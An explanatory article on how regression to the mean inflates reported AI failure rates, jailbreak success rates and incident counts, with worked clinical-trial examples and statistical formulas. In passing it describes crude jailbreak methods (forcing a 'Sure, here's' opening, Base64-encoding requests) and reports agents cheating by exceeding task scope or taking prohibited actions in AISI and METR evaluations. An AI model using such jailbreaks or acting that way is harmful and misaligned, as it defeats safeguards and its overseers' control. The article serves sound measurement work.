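# Regression to the mean in reported AI failures

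## What regression to the mean is, and which AI failure figures it can affect

Regression to the mean is a statistical effect that appears when people select a measurement because it is extreme. A second measurement of the same thing is usually closer to the average, even if nothing has changed in between. Medical statisticians know the effect well, since clinical trials tend to enrol patients because of a bad reading. Similarly, figures about AI failures, such as a model's failure rate, the success rate of an attack on its safeguards, or a month's count of AI accidents, often become news because they are high.

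In an invented example, fifty equally good models each take the same safety test forty times, with a 10% chance of failing each run. Each model should fail about four times, but the worst of the fifty will typically fail eight or nine times by chance. A newspaper reports that this model fails at least a fifth of the time. When somebody tests it again on forty fresh runs, it fails about four times. The chance of eight or more failures in the second test is only about 4%. The model has not improved between the tests, and it was never worse than the other forty-nine.

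Statisticians treat the measured failure rate as the true rate plus chance error. The measured rate is the share of runs that failed in one finite test, and the true rate is the share that would fail if the same test ran without limit under fixed conditions. Across all fifty models the errors roughly cancel. Among the worst scorers they don't, because bad luck helped put those models there, so selecting high values also selects high errors. *Regressive research*, a critique of methods in the study of unconscious mental processes, criticizes the assumption that errors cancel in a group chosen by its scores. In its extreme example, the selection test is no better than a coin toss, and the chosen group falls all the way back to the average.

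Real models differ, so the worst scorer is usually somewhat worse than average as well as unlucky. On a re-test (a new measurement that uses fresh runs and excludes the data used to select the model), its failure rate should fall only part of the way to the average. How far it falls depends on reliability, the share of the variation between measured values that reflects real differences. Reliability ranges from 0, when all the variation is chance, as with the fifty equal models, to 1, when none of it is.

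The reference population is the full set of models, prompts, attacks or systems from which the extreme case was picked, and the figure falls towards that population's average. The population can be hard to establish, since a headline about one model may leave out how many others were tested. The selection rule is the criterion for picking the case, such as the worst of fifty, anything above 15%, or whatever looked alarming enough to write up. Barnett and colleagues (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, found that the effect becomes more noticeable as measurement error grows, and when researchers follow up only a subsample chosen by its first measurement.

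The statistician Francis Galton first noticed the effect in seeds, where large parents produced offspring smaller than themselves and small parents produced larger ones. Galton (1886), in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, then measured it in the heights of 930 adult children of 205 couples. On average, the children's heights differed from the mean by two-thirds as much as their parents' did. The same table also shows that exceptionally tall people had parents less exceptional than themselves, so the effect can't be caused by a force that pulls each new generation towards the average.

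### Real improvement, placebo effects and the regression fallacy

Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, simulated diastolic blood pressure, the lower of the two numbers in a reading, for 1,000 people measured twice with no treatment in between. The average was close to 90 mmHg both times. Senn then did what a clinic does and followed up only the 285 people whose first reading was 95 or more. Their average fell by over 2 mmHg. The people missing from the follow-up account for the apparent improvement: some of the 715 with normal first readings had drifted above 95 by the second measurement, and the clinic never saw them. (The 2 mmHg comes from one simulation; trial data have to settle how large the fall is in actual patients.)

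Real improvement is a change in the true value. If those 285 people had taken a drug that works, their underlying pressure would have dropped, in addition to the 2 mmHg fall that occurred without treatment. A placebo effect is also a real change, caused by the patient's expectations. It is easy to confuse with regression because patients in a placebo group also entered the trial on a bad reading. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies* gives the example of people who seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, and so tend to feel better afterwards whatever the doctor does.

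A trial could separate the placebo effect from regression to the mean by giving some patients the drug, some a placebo and some nothing. All three groups regress equally, so any difference between the placebo group and the untreated group is the placebo effect. Few such trials exist, and Senn thinks they give reliable evidence of a placebo effect only for pain.

The regression fallacy is the mistake of crediting a remedy with a fall that would have happened anyway. Senn gives the example of a road engineer who picks the junctions with the worst accident records, alters them, and compares accidents before and after. Senn points out that sacrificing a chicken at each junction would also look effective by that method. Morton and Torgerson (2005), in a paper also called *Regression to the mean*, say more generally that any intervention aimed at a group far from the average will appear to succeed.

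A developer can make the same mistake by patching a model after a bad safety score, testing it again and crediting the patch with the improvement. Some of that improvement may have nothing to do with the patch. The developer can't tell how much from the two scores alone, but retesting the unpatched model would at least provide a comparison.

Regression to the mean can also be overused as an explanation. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares two pairs of language models question by question, one pair from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family. Accuracy mostly rose on questions where it started low and mostly fell on questions where it started high. That fits regression, although a score near zero has little room to fall in any case. But Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, while Qwen 3 did the opposite. Regression alone doesn't explain why the families would differ by subject,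 so some of the change appears to be real.

### How the AI figures come about

Testers measure a failure rate by running a model many times on a set of prompts or tasks and counting the runs that a judge marks as failures. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the failure was cheating, which meant going outside the permitted scope of a task or taking a prohibited action. The judge was a language model that read the full record of each run, including the reasoning and actions. AISI revised the judge several times to reduce false alarms, and presents the results as lower bounds because the judge may still have missed cases.

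Many failures come to light through red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs or situations in which an AI system fails. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an advantage of red-teaming is that testers can design custom inputs to find a system's worst-case behaviour. Testers therefore select for severity, and more of this selection follows at publication. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, publishes a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It includes 18 cases from METR's own capability evaluations, which are a subset of the cheating attempts METR found, and one view of the list highlights the most severe entries. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research into whether AI models scheme against their users, says that most papers in the area give descriptive statistics, but that much of the discussion centres on cherry-picked examples.

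A jailbreak's attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge decides that the jailbreak worked. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or arranging a request so that a model gives help it should refuse. In a crude jailbreak, the attacker might tell the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's", or rewrite the request in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teaming used to yield mostly qualitative findings but increasingly yields attack success rates. Researchers use these rates to rank both models and attacks.

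A team that has tried several variants of an attack has good reason to lead with the highest success rate, and it may never publish an attack that works only 5% of the time. Rankings of attacks also have weaknesses besides chance error. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that changing the evaluation procedure can move the same family of attacks from the top to the bottom.

Incident counts come from collected reports rather than tests. An incident is a reported event in which an AI system in use caused or nearly caused harm. Contributors send articles to the AI Incident Database, where human editors review them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically gathers news stories in many languages and files events that could plausibly lead to harm separately, as hazards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for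 2025, up from 233 in 2024. It also gives a monthly peak of 435 in the OECD's monitor in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. A peak month is picked out because its count is extreme, and extreme counts tend to be followed by lower ones, but a fall is far from certain while reporting is rising.

Severity determines much of what gets into these databases. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel in which someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The report then has to be picked up by the database and judged to fit its definition. Acute, dramatic and novel harms to vocal, English-speaking victims are likely to get through, while slow and diffuse harms mostly aren't. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) also warns that the AI Incident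 Database is not a representative sample, because the press favours surprising or controversial events. As Mengesha and colleagues stress, a raw count also mixes the frequency of harm per use with the amount of use and people's readiness to report, so a jump in the count is ambiguous even before considering chance.

### Whether it can happen, how often, and how bad

A report of an AI failure may state that the failure can happen, how often it happens, or how bad the worst case is. These claims need different evidence, and regression to the mean affects them differently.

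One sound example is enough to show that a failure can happen. According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but, as currently practised, can't put a number on the risk. Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that when testers reproduce a harmful output, the strength of the evidence that the model is capable of it depends only on the procedure's false-alarm rate. Kaur also shows that if the failure is rare, a clean set of results is almost as probable for a capable model as for an incapable one, so it provides little evidence either way. A model that fails in 20% of runs on the first test and 2% on a re-test can still fail, so regression to the mean doesn't undermine a reproduced failure as evidence that the failure is possible.

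*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) shows how far apart the answers to "can it happen" and "how often" may be. Two language models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, answered 5,694 prompts five times each in one experiment and 150 times each in a separate one. The overall failure rates hardly differed between the two experiments, but the number of prompts that produced at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554 for one model and from 84 to 290 for the other.

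In the same data, regression to the mean also raises some measured failure rates. A prompt with no failures in five tries has a measured rate of zero, the lowest possible, but for one of the models, 16% of such prompts produced a failure in the longer experiment.

Regression to the mean bears directly on claims about how often a failure happens. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a new jailbreak that succeeds on 65% of requests, compared with 40% for an older one. The comparison accurately describes those particular runs, but most readers will take it as an estimate of how the two attacks would perform in general. If the 65% was the best of many attempts, selecting it introduced error into that estimate, and the true rate is probably lower.

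Kaur argues that a harm rate is never a property of the model alone. It also depends on how testers elicit the behaviour, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling protocol, and changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same. A second team that gets a lower figure using a stricter judge therefore may not have observed regression to the mean, and can't tell how much of the difference is due to it. The true rate is defined under fixed conditions, so only a re-test under the same conditions estimates it.

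Regression to the mean does not affect claims about the worst case, because they concern the extreme itself. The most harmful output anyone has drawn from a model remains on record even if the next thousand outputs are mild, and further searching can only leave that maximum unchanged or raise it.

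## What clinical trials show when they enrol patients with high disease activity

Senn's simulated clinic recorded a fall of just over 2 mmHg in untreated blood pressure, but real trials can record much larger falls. *Regression towards the mean* (Bland, 2004) describes an Australian trial of mild hypertension that enrolled people whose diastolic pressure averaged between 95 and 110 mmHg over two visits. In the placebo group, the average fell by 6.6 mmHg, from just over 100 to about 94. Pressure fell more in people who started higher, by 5.0 mmHg for those who started between 95 and 99, 7.4 for those between 100 and 104, and 9.2 for those between 105 and 109. Bland thinks the placebo is unlikely to explain this pattern. Regression to the mean predicts it, because chance is likely to have raised a reading far above the average by more than a reading close to it.

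### Why patients tend to enter trials during a flare

Many chronic diseases fluctuate. A person with arthritis, for example, has a usual level of pain and flares that temporarily raise it. A high pain rating during a flare is accurate, but the flare has often passed by the next measurement, so it affects a trial's figures much as measurement error does. Medical researchers count the effects of both as regression to the mean, provided the patient's usual level stays the same.

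People also choose when to see a doctor, and they often go during a flare. Whitney and Von Korff (1992), in *Regression to the mean in treated versus untreated chronic pain*, estimated how much this matters for chronic pain in and around the jaw joint. They followed 147 people who had sought treatment and a random sample of 95 who had the same condition but hadn't. A year later, the first group's pain had fallen by an average of 14.7 points, while the second group's hadn't fallen at all. But the first group had started with more pain, and people who started with similar pain improved to much the same extent with or without treatment. Nobody had assigned the treatment at random, so it may have had a small benefit, but the comparison suggests that it accounts for little of the 14.7-point fall.

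A trial's enrolment threshold then selects for flares again. Current guidelines suggest enrolling people who rate their pain at 4 or more out of 10, according to *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers want patients who have room to improve. But someone whose usual pain is 3 can qualify by rating it 5 in a bad week, and someone whose usual pain is 5 can be excluded for rating it 3 in a good one. As a group, the people enrolled are therefore in more pain than usual, and their average tends to fall afterwards.

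### How large a fall to expect

If a measurement has a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, statisticians can calculate the expected fall in advance. Linden (2026), in *Regression to the Mean-Adjusted Sample-Size Determination*, uses this formula for a study that enrols people above a threshold:

expected fall = σ(1 − ρ)λ(z)

- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the measurement in the reference population, which describes how widely the values spread.
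- ρ (rho) is the correlation between the first and second measurements of the same people.
- z is the distance from the population mean up to the threshold, in standard deviations: (threshold − mean) / σ.
- λ(z) (lambda) is the distance from the population mean up to the average selected patient, also in standard deviations. It equals φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of the curve that lies below z.

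If the measurement has the same spread both times and each patient's usual level stays the same, the correlation ρ between the two measurements is the reliability, and 1 − ρ is the share of the variation that comes from measurement error and temporary flares.

The 28-joint disease activity score for rheumatoid arthritis combines counts of swollen and tender joints with a blood marker of inflammation and the patient's rating of their own health. A higher score means worse disease. Suppose the score averages 4.5 in a population of patients, with a standard deviation of 1.2 and a correlation of 0.6 between visits, and a trial enrols everyone above 5.1.

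The threshold is 0.6 points above the mean, or half a standard deviation, so z is 0.5 and λ(z) is about 1.14. The enrolled patients therefore average 1.2 × 1.14 = 1.37 points above the mean, a score of 5.87. At the next visit they keep, on average, 0.6 of that excess, or 0.82 points, and score 5.32. The expected fall without any treatment is about 0.55 points.

A threshold of 6.0 would raise the expected fall to about 0.83. With the original threshold and a higher correlation of 0.8 between visits, the expected fall would be only about 0.27.

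Bland checks a simpler version of the calculation on real data. Two observers each measured the pulse of the same 185 students. The first readings averaged 72.6 beats per minute, and the correlation between the two observers' readings was 0.675. Students whose first reading was above 90 averaged 100.2 on that reading, which is 27.6 above the mean. They should keep 0.675 of that excess on the second reading and average 91.2. They actually averaged 90.4.

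The correlation used in the formula must match the time between the two measurements, because it usually weakens as that time grows. Bland cites blood pressure data from the Framingham study, in which the correlation declined steadily over the years. Linden assumes that the two measurements follow a joint normal distribution, and warns that the formula becomes less accurate as real data depart from it. The version above also assumes equal spread at both measurements. If the second spread is much wider, the fall shrinks and can become a rise. Pass/fail results require a different version of the formula.

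Even with those reservations, the calculation can show that regression to the mean may explain much of a before-and-after improvement. In one of Linden's examples, a study enrols people at least 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the researchers expect an improvement of 8 points. With a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.6, regression to the mean would account for nearly 7.8 of those points.

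### Rheumatoid arthritis

Placebo arms show how much patients improve without the drug on trial, but that improvement can include a psychological placebo effect as well as regression to the mean. In *Assessment of Placebo Response in Objective and Subjective Outcome Measures*, Vollert, Cook and colleagues (2020) tried to find out which mattered more by comparing pain with blood tests. The data came from 788 patients in the placebo arms of five rheumatoid arthritis trials.

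The patients rated their pain on a scale of up to 100 mm. The two blood measures were C-reactive protein, which the liver releases during inflammation, and the erythrocyte sedimentation rate, the speed at which red blood cells sink in a tube, which also rises with inflammation. Vollert and colleagues reasoned that expectations can alter a pain rating much more easily than a laboratory result, so pain should improve more than the blood markers if the psychological effect dominated.

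All three measures improved over twelve weeks, each by roughly a quarter of its typical starting value. The table gives the figures from Vollert and colleagues, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The starting value is the mean for pain and the median for the blood markers.

| Measure | Start | Fall at 12 weeks | Same fall, without the fifth trial | Correlation of change with baseline | Correlation of change with average of baseline and week 12 |
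|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain (mm) | 59 | 14 (12 to 16) | 7 (5 to 9) | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| C-reactive protein (mg/dL) | 1.90 | 0.51 (0.47 to 0.56) | 0.18 (0.17 to 0.19) | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Sedimentation rate (mm/h) | 43 | 11 (10 to 12) | 8 (7 to 8) | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Regression explains the blood results more naturally than a purely psychological placebo effect does. Regression is to be expected because the trials set minimum levels for these markers at enrolment, between 0.63 and 1.47 mg/dL for C-reactive protein or 28 to 30 mm/h for the sedimentation rate. Believing in an injection may make pain easier to bear, but it is hard to see why it would lower C-reactive protein by about the same proportion. None of the trials set a minimum for pain, but pain was high at enrolment. Vollert and colleagues link pain to the severity of the inflammation, so selecting patients with high inflammation would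 also tend to select patients with high pain.

Different measures often improved in different patients. Improvement in pain correlated only weakly with improvement in either blood marker (about 0.25), and the two markers correlated with each other at 0.48. This is consistent with each measure returning toward its average largely independently of the others, although measurement noise would also weaken the correlations.

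The moderate correlations with baseline in the last two columns of the table are not direct evidence that sicker patients improved more. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) gives two reasons why statisticians distrust this kind of analysis: regression to the mean and mathematical coupling. Coupling occurs because the baseline appears on both sides of the comparison. Improvement is the baseline minus the later value, so an error that raises the baseline also raises the improvement.

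Using the average of the two measurements largely avoids this problem. An error in the baseline still raises both the average and the improvement, but an error in the week-12 value raises the average and lowers the improvement. If both measurements are equally noisy, the two distortions cancel. With the average, the correlations in the placebo arms almost disappeared. Patients whose disease was severe at both measurements hardly improved more than the rest, so most of the apparent link with baseline could come from baselines that were temporarily high. Vollert and colleagues also suggest that enrolment minimums could explain the weak correlations. A minimum excludes low values at baseline but not at week 12, which lowers the correlation with the average and could hide a real link.

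The biggest weakness is that none of the five trials had an untreated arm, so Vollert and colleagues couldn't measure regression separately. Most patients in the placebo arms were also taking real drugs, such as methotrexate, as standard care. In four trials they had been on a stable dose, but the fifth enrolled people who had never taken methotrexate and may have started it during the trial. Leaving that trial out halves the fall in pain and cuts the fall in C-reactive protein by about two-thirds, so newly started drugs could account for much of the overall improvement.

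The later results also suggest that something besides regression contributed. By week 24, the falls had grown to 20 mm for pain, 1.16 mg/dL for C-reactive protein and 25 mm/h for the sedimentation rate. If patients had simply enrolled during short flares, most of the fall should have happened by week 12. Slower swings in the disease or the continuing drug treatment would fit the longer decline better.

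Another rheumatoid arthritis trial gives somewhat more support to a psychological effect. Standish, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive analysis of treatment response phenotypes in rheumatoid arthritis for pharmacogenetic studies*, analysed a trial of the drug golimumab in which the disease activity score averaged 5.93 before treatment. It improved by 0.64 points on placebo and 1.89 on the drug. The placebo improvement was 38% as large as the drug's for swollen joints and 35% for tender joints, but only 24% for C-reactive protein. Standish and colleagues point out that the idea of being on treatment can have more influence on clinical measurements that are subjective. But C-reactive protein also improved on placebo. Patients' disease activity scores also typically fluctuated during the trial by about 0.7 points that neither the drug nor the placebo explained. Fluctuations of that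 size could produce substantial regression, although better care and more regular use of methotrexate during the trial could also have contributed to the improvement on placebo.

### Knee osteoarthritis

A cohort study can get closer to an untreated arm because it follows people whether or not they are having a flare. Englund and Turkiewicz (2024), in *Regression to the mean for physical function and quality of life*, used the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American cohort with yearly follow-ups. They found 547 people who, at one or more follow-ups, would have met the usual entry criteria for a knee osteoarthritis trial, including a pain rating between 4 and 9 out of 10. They treated that follow-up as the person's entry into a hypothetical trial.

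These people averaged about 18 at the yearly follow-ups on a 68-point scale of physical function, where higher scores are worse. They averaged 23 when they qualified for the imaginary trial, then improved by 2.5 points after one year (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 3.2) and by 3.1 after two. Their quality of life, on a 100-point scale where higher scores are better, averaged about 51 at the yearly follow-ups and 43 when they qualified. It improved by 2.7 points after one year and 4.2 after two. No trial treatment could have caused these improvements, though the cohort's members could still get ordinary care.

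The entry criteria selected people on pain, but their physical function and quality of life were also unusually bad at selection and improved afterwards. Selecting on one measure can therefore produce regression in others that tend to move with it. The improvement was slow, with function closing only about half of the five-point gap after a year, perhaps because bad spells in osteoarthritis can last a long time.

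Englund and Turkiewicz used the same cohort to estimate that regression improves pain scores by about 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10. Lund University's *New study questions the efficacy of many osteoarthritis treatments* compares this with the average improvement in knee osteoarthritis trials, which is often only 1 to 2.5 points. On those figures, regression could account for between two-fifths and all of a trial's before-and-after improvement.

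A separate estimate concerns two national programmes of exercise and education for people with osteoarthritis, one in Denmark and one in Sweden. Neither reported a control group, so Englund and Turkiewicz (2021), in *Size of Regression to the Mean in First-Line Interventions for Osteoarthritis*, calculated the expected improvement from a formula:

expected improvement = (1 − ICC) × (difference in means)

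ICC is the intraclass correlation coefficient, which measures how well repeated measurements of the same people agree and is used here to estimate reliability. The difference in means is how much more pain the participants had at the start, on average, than the wider population of people with symptomatic knee osteoarthritis. The formula is essentially the threshold formula with the actual gap between the two groups in place of σλ(z), so it is useful when the researcher knows how extreme a group was but doesn't know an exact threshold.

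The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was about 0.53, so regression to the mean should remove about 47% of participants' excess pain. Englund and Turkiewicz assumed an excess of 0.4 to 1.3 points, which gives an expected improvement of 0.2 to 0.6 points. The programmes reported improvements of 1.3 points in Denmark and 1.0 in Sweden, so regression to the mean could account for between about 15% (0.2 of 1.3) and 60% (0.6 of 1.0) of the improvement. People with knee osteoarthritis in the American cohort improved by 0.5 points over a year, which is within the expected range.

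That range is wide mostly because the reference population is uncertain. Average pain differs between cohorts of people with symptomatic knee osteoarthritis, and nobody knows exactly which population the participants came from. The formula also assumes that people joined because of the pain they reported at the start. If some joined because their usual pain was worse than other people's, less of their excess pain would disappear.

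*Brain Connectivity Predicts Placebo Response across Chronic Pain Clinical Trials* provides some contrary evidence. It is a rare case in which researchers followed an untreated group, and they found no significant change in the group's pain over three months. The group began with 53 people with knee osteoarthritis, of whom 42 finished. A subgroup of 20, whom the researchers chose to match the trial patients on age, gender and average starting pain, also showed no significant change. This should lower confidence in any claim that osteoarthritis patients always improve by a point after enrolment. But 20 people are too few to rule out a fall of about half a point, and the result for the larger group was close to the usual cut-off for significance (p = 0.062).

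A much larger body of data is consistent with regression to the mean but does not prove it. *Placebo Response to Oral Administration in Osteoarthritis Clinical Trials* (Wen, Luo and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 130 trials, with 12,673 participants in total, and found that improvement on placebo was associated with baseline pain, stiffness and function. Improvement was also associated with other factors, including trial size and publication year.

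### Higher thresholds, and mixed results in epilepsy

Kamerman and Vollert (2022), in *Greater baseline pain inclusion criteria in clinical trials*, modelled the effect of raising a chronic pain trial's entry threshold from 3 to 4 or 5 out of 10. They applied averages, spreads and correlations from existing trials to a hypothetical placebo group. Each increase in the threshold raised pain at the start of the trial more than at the end, so the fall in pain grew.

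The smallest fall was 0.13 points, with a threshold of 3, an average pain of 6.5, a standard deviation of 1.6 and a correlation of 0.44. The largest was 0.78 points, with a threshold of 5, an average of 6, a standard deviation of 1.8 and a correlation of 0.19. Both thresholds are below the average, so z is negative, and the threshold formula gives falls of about 0.03 and 0.70. Both are within the model's margins of error, though the smaller is only just within them. A trial still needs some threshold, because it can't test whether a painkiller works on patients with hardly any pain. Kamerman and Vollert think 3 out of 10 is the best compromise.

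Their largest figure is below the estimate of about 1 point for knee osteoarthritis, but the two methods measure somewhat different things. The model starts from the average pain of people in trials, which is already high, while the osteoarthritis estimate starts from a cohort that also includes people in years when their pain is milder.

Epilepsy trials provide less consistent evidence. They require a minimum number of seizures, so a person whose long-run rate is below that minimum can qualify only when having more seizures than usual. Such people are likely to enter just above the minimum and then improve whatever treatment they get. Kerr, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Patterns of seizure frequency reduction in clinical trial participants* by checking whether patients with fewer seizures at baseline had larger percentage reductions afterwards.

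Only three of the 11 trials showed a pattern consistent with regression to the mean. Six showed no significant association between baseline seizure frequency and improvement. In the other two, patients with fewer seizures at baseline improved more, but only if they were taking the active drug, which suggests the drug may work better for them.

The six trials that found no association may still have had some regression. Comparing patients with low and high baselines misses any fall that both groups share, and the trials weren't designed to answer this question. When Kerr and colleagues pooled the six, the pattern was in the expected direction but wasn't statistically significant. The three trials that did find an association don't prove that regression caused it. Kerr and colleagues lacked good seizure diaries from before and after the trials, so they couldn't check whether patients had enrolled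 during a bad spell.

### What trials do about it

A randomised control arm is the main protection against mistaking regression for an effect of the drug. A trial enrols patients who meet its threshold and then assigns them to arms at random, so each arm should contain about the same number of people in a flare. Regression should then lower the scores in both arms by about the same amount. The fall in the placebo arm is the sum of regression and any placebo effect. The fall in the drug arm also includes the effect of the drug, which can be found by subtracting the placebo arm's fall from the drug arm's.

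In the Australian hypertension trial, blood pressure fell by 12.2 mmHg in the active arm and by 6.6 mmHg in the placebo arm, so the estimated effect of treatment is 5.6 mmHg. That comparison is sound, but the fall in the active arm still includes the other 6.6 mmHg, so quoting all 12.2 mmHg as the effect of treatment more than doubles it. The Danish and Swedish exercise programmes had only a before-and-after figure like the 12.2 mmHg, and so does a developer who patches a model and re-tests only the patched version.

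The subtraction also depends on both arms having room to improve. In two of the three epilepsy trials whose results fitted regression to the mean, patients near the entry minimum improved more in both arms, and the difference between the arms remained. In the third, a trial of levetiracetam, patients on the drug were already responding so well that regression could add little. Patients on placebo still improved more near the minimum, which narrowed the gap between the arms. Kerr and colleagues conclude that the trial underestimated the drug's effect.

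Random allocation can leave one arm slightly sicker than the other by chance. Bland shows that comparing each arm's change from baseline overcorrects for this difference and favours the arm that started sicker. Suppose the drug arm starts 0.5 points higher on the disease activity score, the correlation between visits is 0.6 and the drug does nothing. At follow-up the drug arm should be 0.3 points higher, so it will have fallen 0.2 points more than the placebo arm, which would look like an effect of the drug.

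Bland recommends analysis of covariance instead, as do Chen and colleagues. This method uses the trial's own data to estimate how strongly the follow-up score depends on the baseline score. In the example, each extra point at baseline would predict 0.6 extra points at follow-up, so the analysis would deduct 0.3 points from the drug arm's follow-up score and correctly show no effect. This makes the comparison between arms fairer, but the fall within each arm still includes regression to the mean.

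Repeated baseline measurements do reduce that fall. Some trials have a run-in period, in which researchers measure patients several times before treatment starts, so that a single bad day counts for less. The rules for biologic drugs in England and Wales similarly require a rheumatoid arthritis patient to score above 5.1 on two occasions a month apart, according to *Predictors, demographics and frequency of sustained remission and low disease activity*.

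If the trial in the illustrative case enrols patients on the average of two visits, and scores from any two visits correlate at 0.6, the expected fall from that average is about 0.32 points instead of 0.55. Some fall remains because a patient can have two bad visits in a row. The Australian hypertension trial averaged four readings over two visits, and blood pressure in its placebo arm still fell by 6.6 mmHg.

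Bland suggests the stricter approach of selecting patients on one baseline measurement and using another, preferably from a different day, as the starting point for the analysis. In the illustrative case, patients who score above 5.1 at the first visit average 5.87 at that visit and 5.32 at both the second and third. Measuring change from the second visit makes the expected fall without treatment zero, because the calculation no longer includes the first visit's flares and errors.

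## How far a selected failure rate should fall on a re-test

The threshold formula from clinical trials assumes a measurement with a bell-shaped distribution. AI tests usually count failures instead, and readers often know the exact count, such as 6 failures in 20 runs. Linden notes that Khan and Olivier extended the threshold formula to pass/fail data, but a reader who knows the exact count can calculate the expected re-test rate more simply with the beta-binomial model.

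### A formula for pass/fail data

Suppose a developer runs each of many scenarios n times, and one scenario fails x times. Many true failure rates could have produced that count. The calculation weights each possible rate by how likely the count would be at that rate and by how common the rate is in the reference population.

If the scenario's true rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of x failures is proportional to:

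p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

The usual way to describe how common each true rate is in the population is a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its height at p is proportional to:

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The mean of this distribution is m = a / (a + b). If M = a + b, the variance of the true rates is m(1 − m) / (M + 1), so for a given m, a larger M means that the true rates differ less between scenarios.

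Multiplying the two expressions gives the distribution of true rates among scenarios that failed exactly x times:

p^(a + x − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − x − 1)

This is another beta distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + n − x in place of b. Its mean is therefore (a + x) / (a + b + n). Since a equals mM and x equals n times the measured rate, that mean rearranges to:

expected re-test rate = m + [n / (n + M)] × (measured rate − m)

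The fraction n / (n + M) is both the share of the excess that should remain on a re-test and the reliability of the measured rate. On average, the variance from chance error is M/n times the variance of the true rates, so real differences make up 1 / (1 + M/n) of the total variance, which equals n / (n + M). M can also be read as a number of runs, because the expected re-test rate is the rate we would get by adding M runs that failed at the population's average rate to the scenario's measured runs.

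In a population with a mean failure rate of 5% and an M of 20, the true rates have a standard deviation of just under 5 points. A scenario that failed 6 of 20 runs has a measured rate of 30%, which is 25 points above the mean. Because n and M are both 20, half of that excess should remain, and the scenario should re-test at 17.5%. The expected fall is much smaller when the measured rate comes from many runs. A scenario that failed 60 of 200 runs also has a measured rate of 30%, but 200/220 of its excess should remain, so it should re-test at about 27.7%.

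The same formula raises unusually low rates, so a scenario with no failures in 20 runs should re-test at 2.5%.

These are averages over many re-tests, and the result of a single short re-test can easily differ from them. For the scenario that failed 6 of 20 runs, the chance of 6 or more failures in the next 20 is 16% under the model. So if a re-test is as small as the first test, seeing no fall is weak evidence against regression to the mean.

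The beta distribution is also an assumption. Suppose instead that most scenarios fail 1% of the time and the rest fail 30% of the time, with the same overall mean of 5%. A scenario that fails in six of 20 runs is almost certainly from the second group, so its failure rate shouldn't fall on a re-test. Under a beta distribution with the same mean and spread, the expected rate would fall to 26%.

### How alike the true rates are

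M depends on what is being compared. The fifty equally good models in the invented safety test have identical true rates, so M is infinite and none of the worst model's excess should remain on a re-test. Questions within a benchmark differ widely. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that a beta distribution with an M of 1 was a good fit to models' success rates on individual questions. With an M that low, a model tends to get a question right nearly every time or hardly ever.

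If M is 1, a question that a model failed in 6 of 20 runs, from a population with a mean failure rate of 5%, should have a failure rate of 28.8% on a re-test. With the same M, even a single failure in a single run is informative, since half of its excess over the mean should remain. Wang also found that M tends to be smaller for more accurate models and larger for very weak ones. All of Wang's data come from tests of whether answers are correct, so M could be quite different for refusals or for cheating by agents.

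### The best of many attempts

A team tries 50 jailbreaks, each on 50 harmful requests. Every jailbreak has a 20% chance of working on any request, so each should succeed about 10 times. The best of the 50 will typically succeed 16 or 17 times, a rate of about 33%. If the team publishes that rate and somebody repeats the test, it should fall to about 20%. The overestimate in the published rate is called the winner's curse.

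Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for its size:

expected excess = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

K is the number of candidates and σ is the standard deviation of the chance error in each score. The first factor is the average maximum of K independent standard normal draws, which is about 2.25 for 50 draws. For a 20% success rate on 50 requests, σ is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. The expected excess with 50 candidates is therefore 12.7 points, slightly less than an exact calculation gives.

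The table shows the excess from the same formula, in percentage points, when every attack has a true success rate of 20%.

| Attacks tried | 50 requests each | 200 requests each | 1,000 requests each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 12.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 17.2 | 8.6 | 3.8 |

Quadrupling the number of requests halves the excess, but trying 500 attacks instead of 50 increases it by only about a third. So a reader who knows only roughly how many attacks a team tried can still make a useful estimate.

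If the 50 attacks instead differed, with an average success rate of 20% and an M of 20, a winner that scored 44% should re-test at about 37%. The beta-binomial formula needs no further correction for the number of attacks if m and M describe all 50 and the team picked the winner on its score alone. The number of attacks affects how high the top score is likely to be, and the formula already uses that score.

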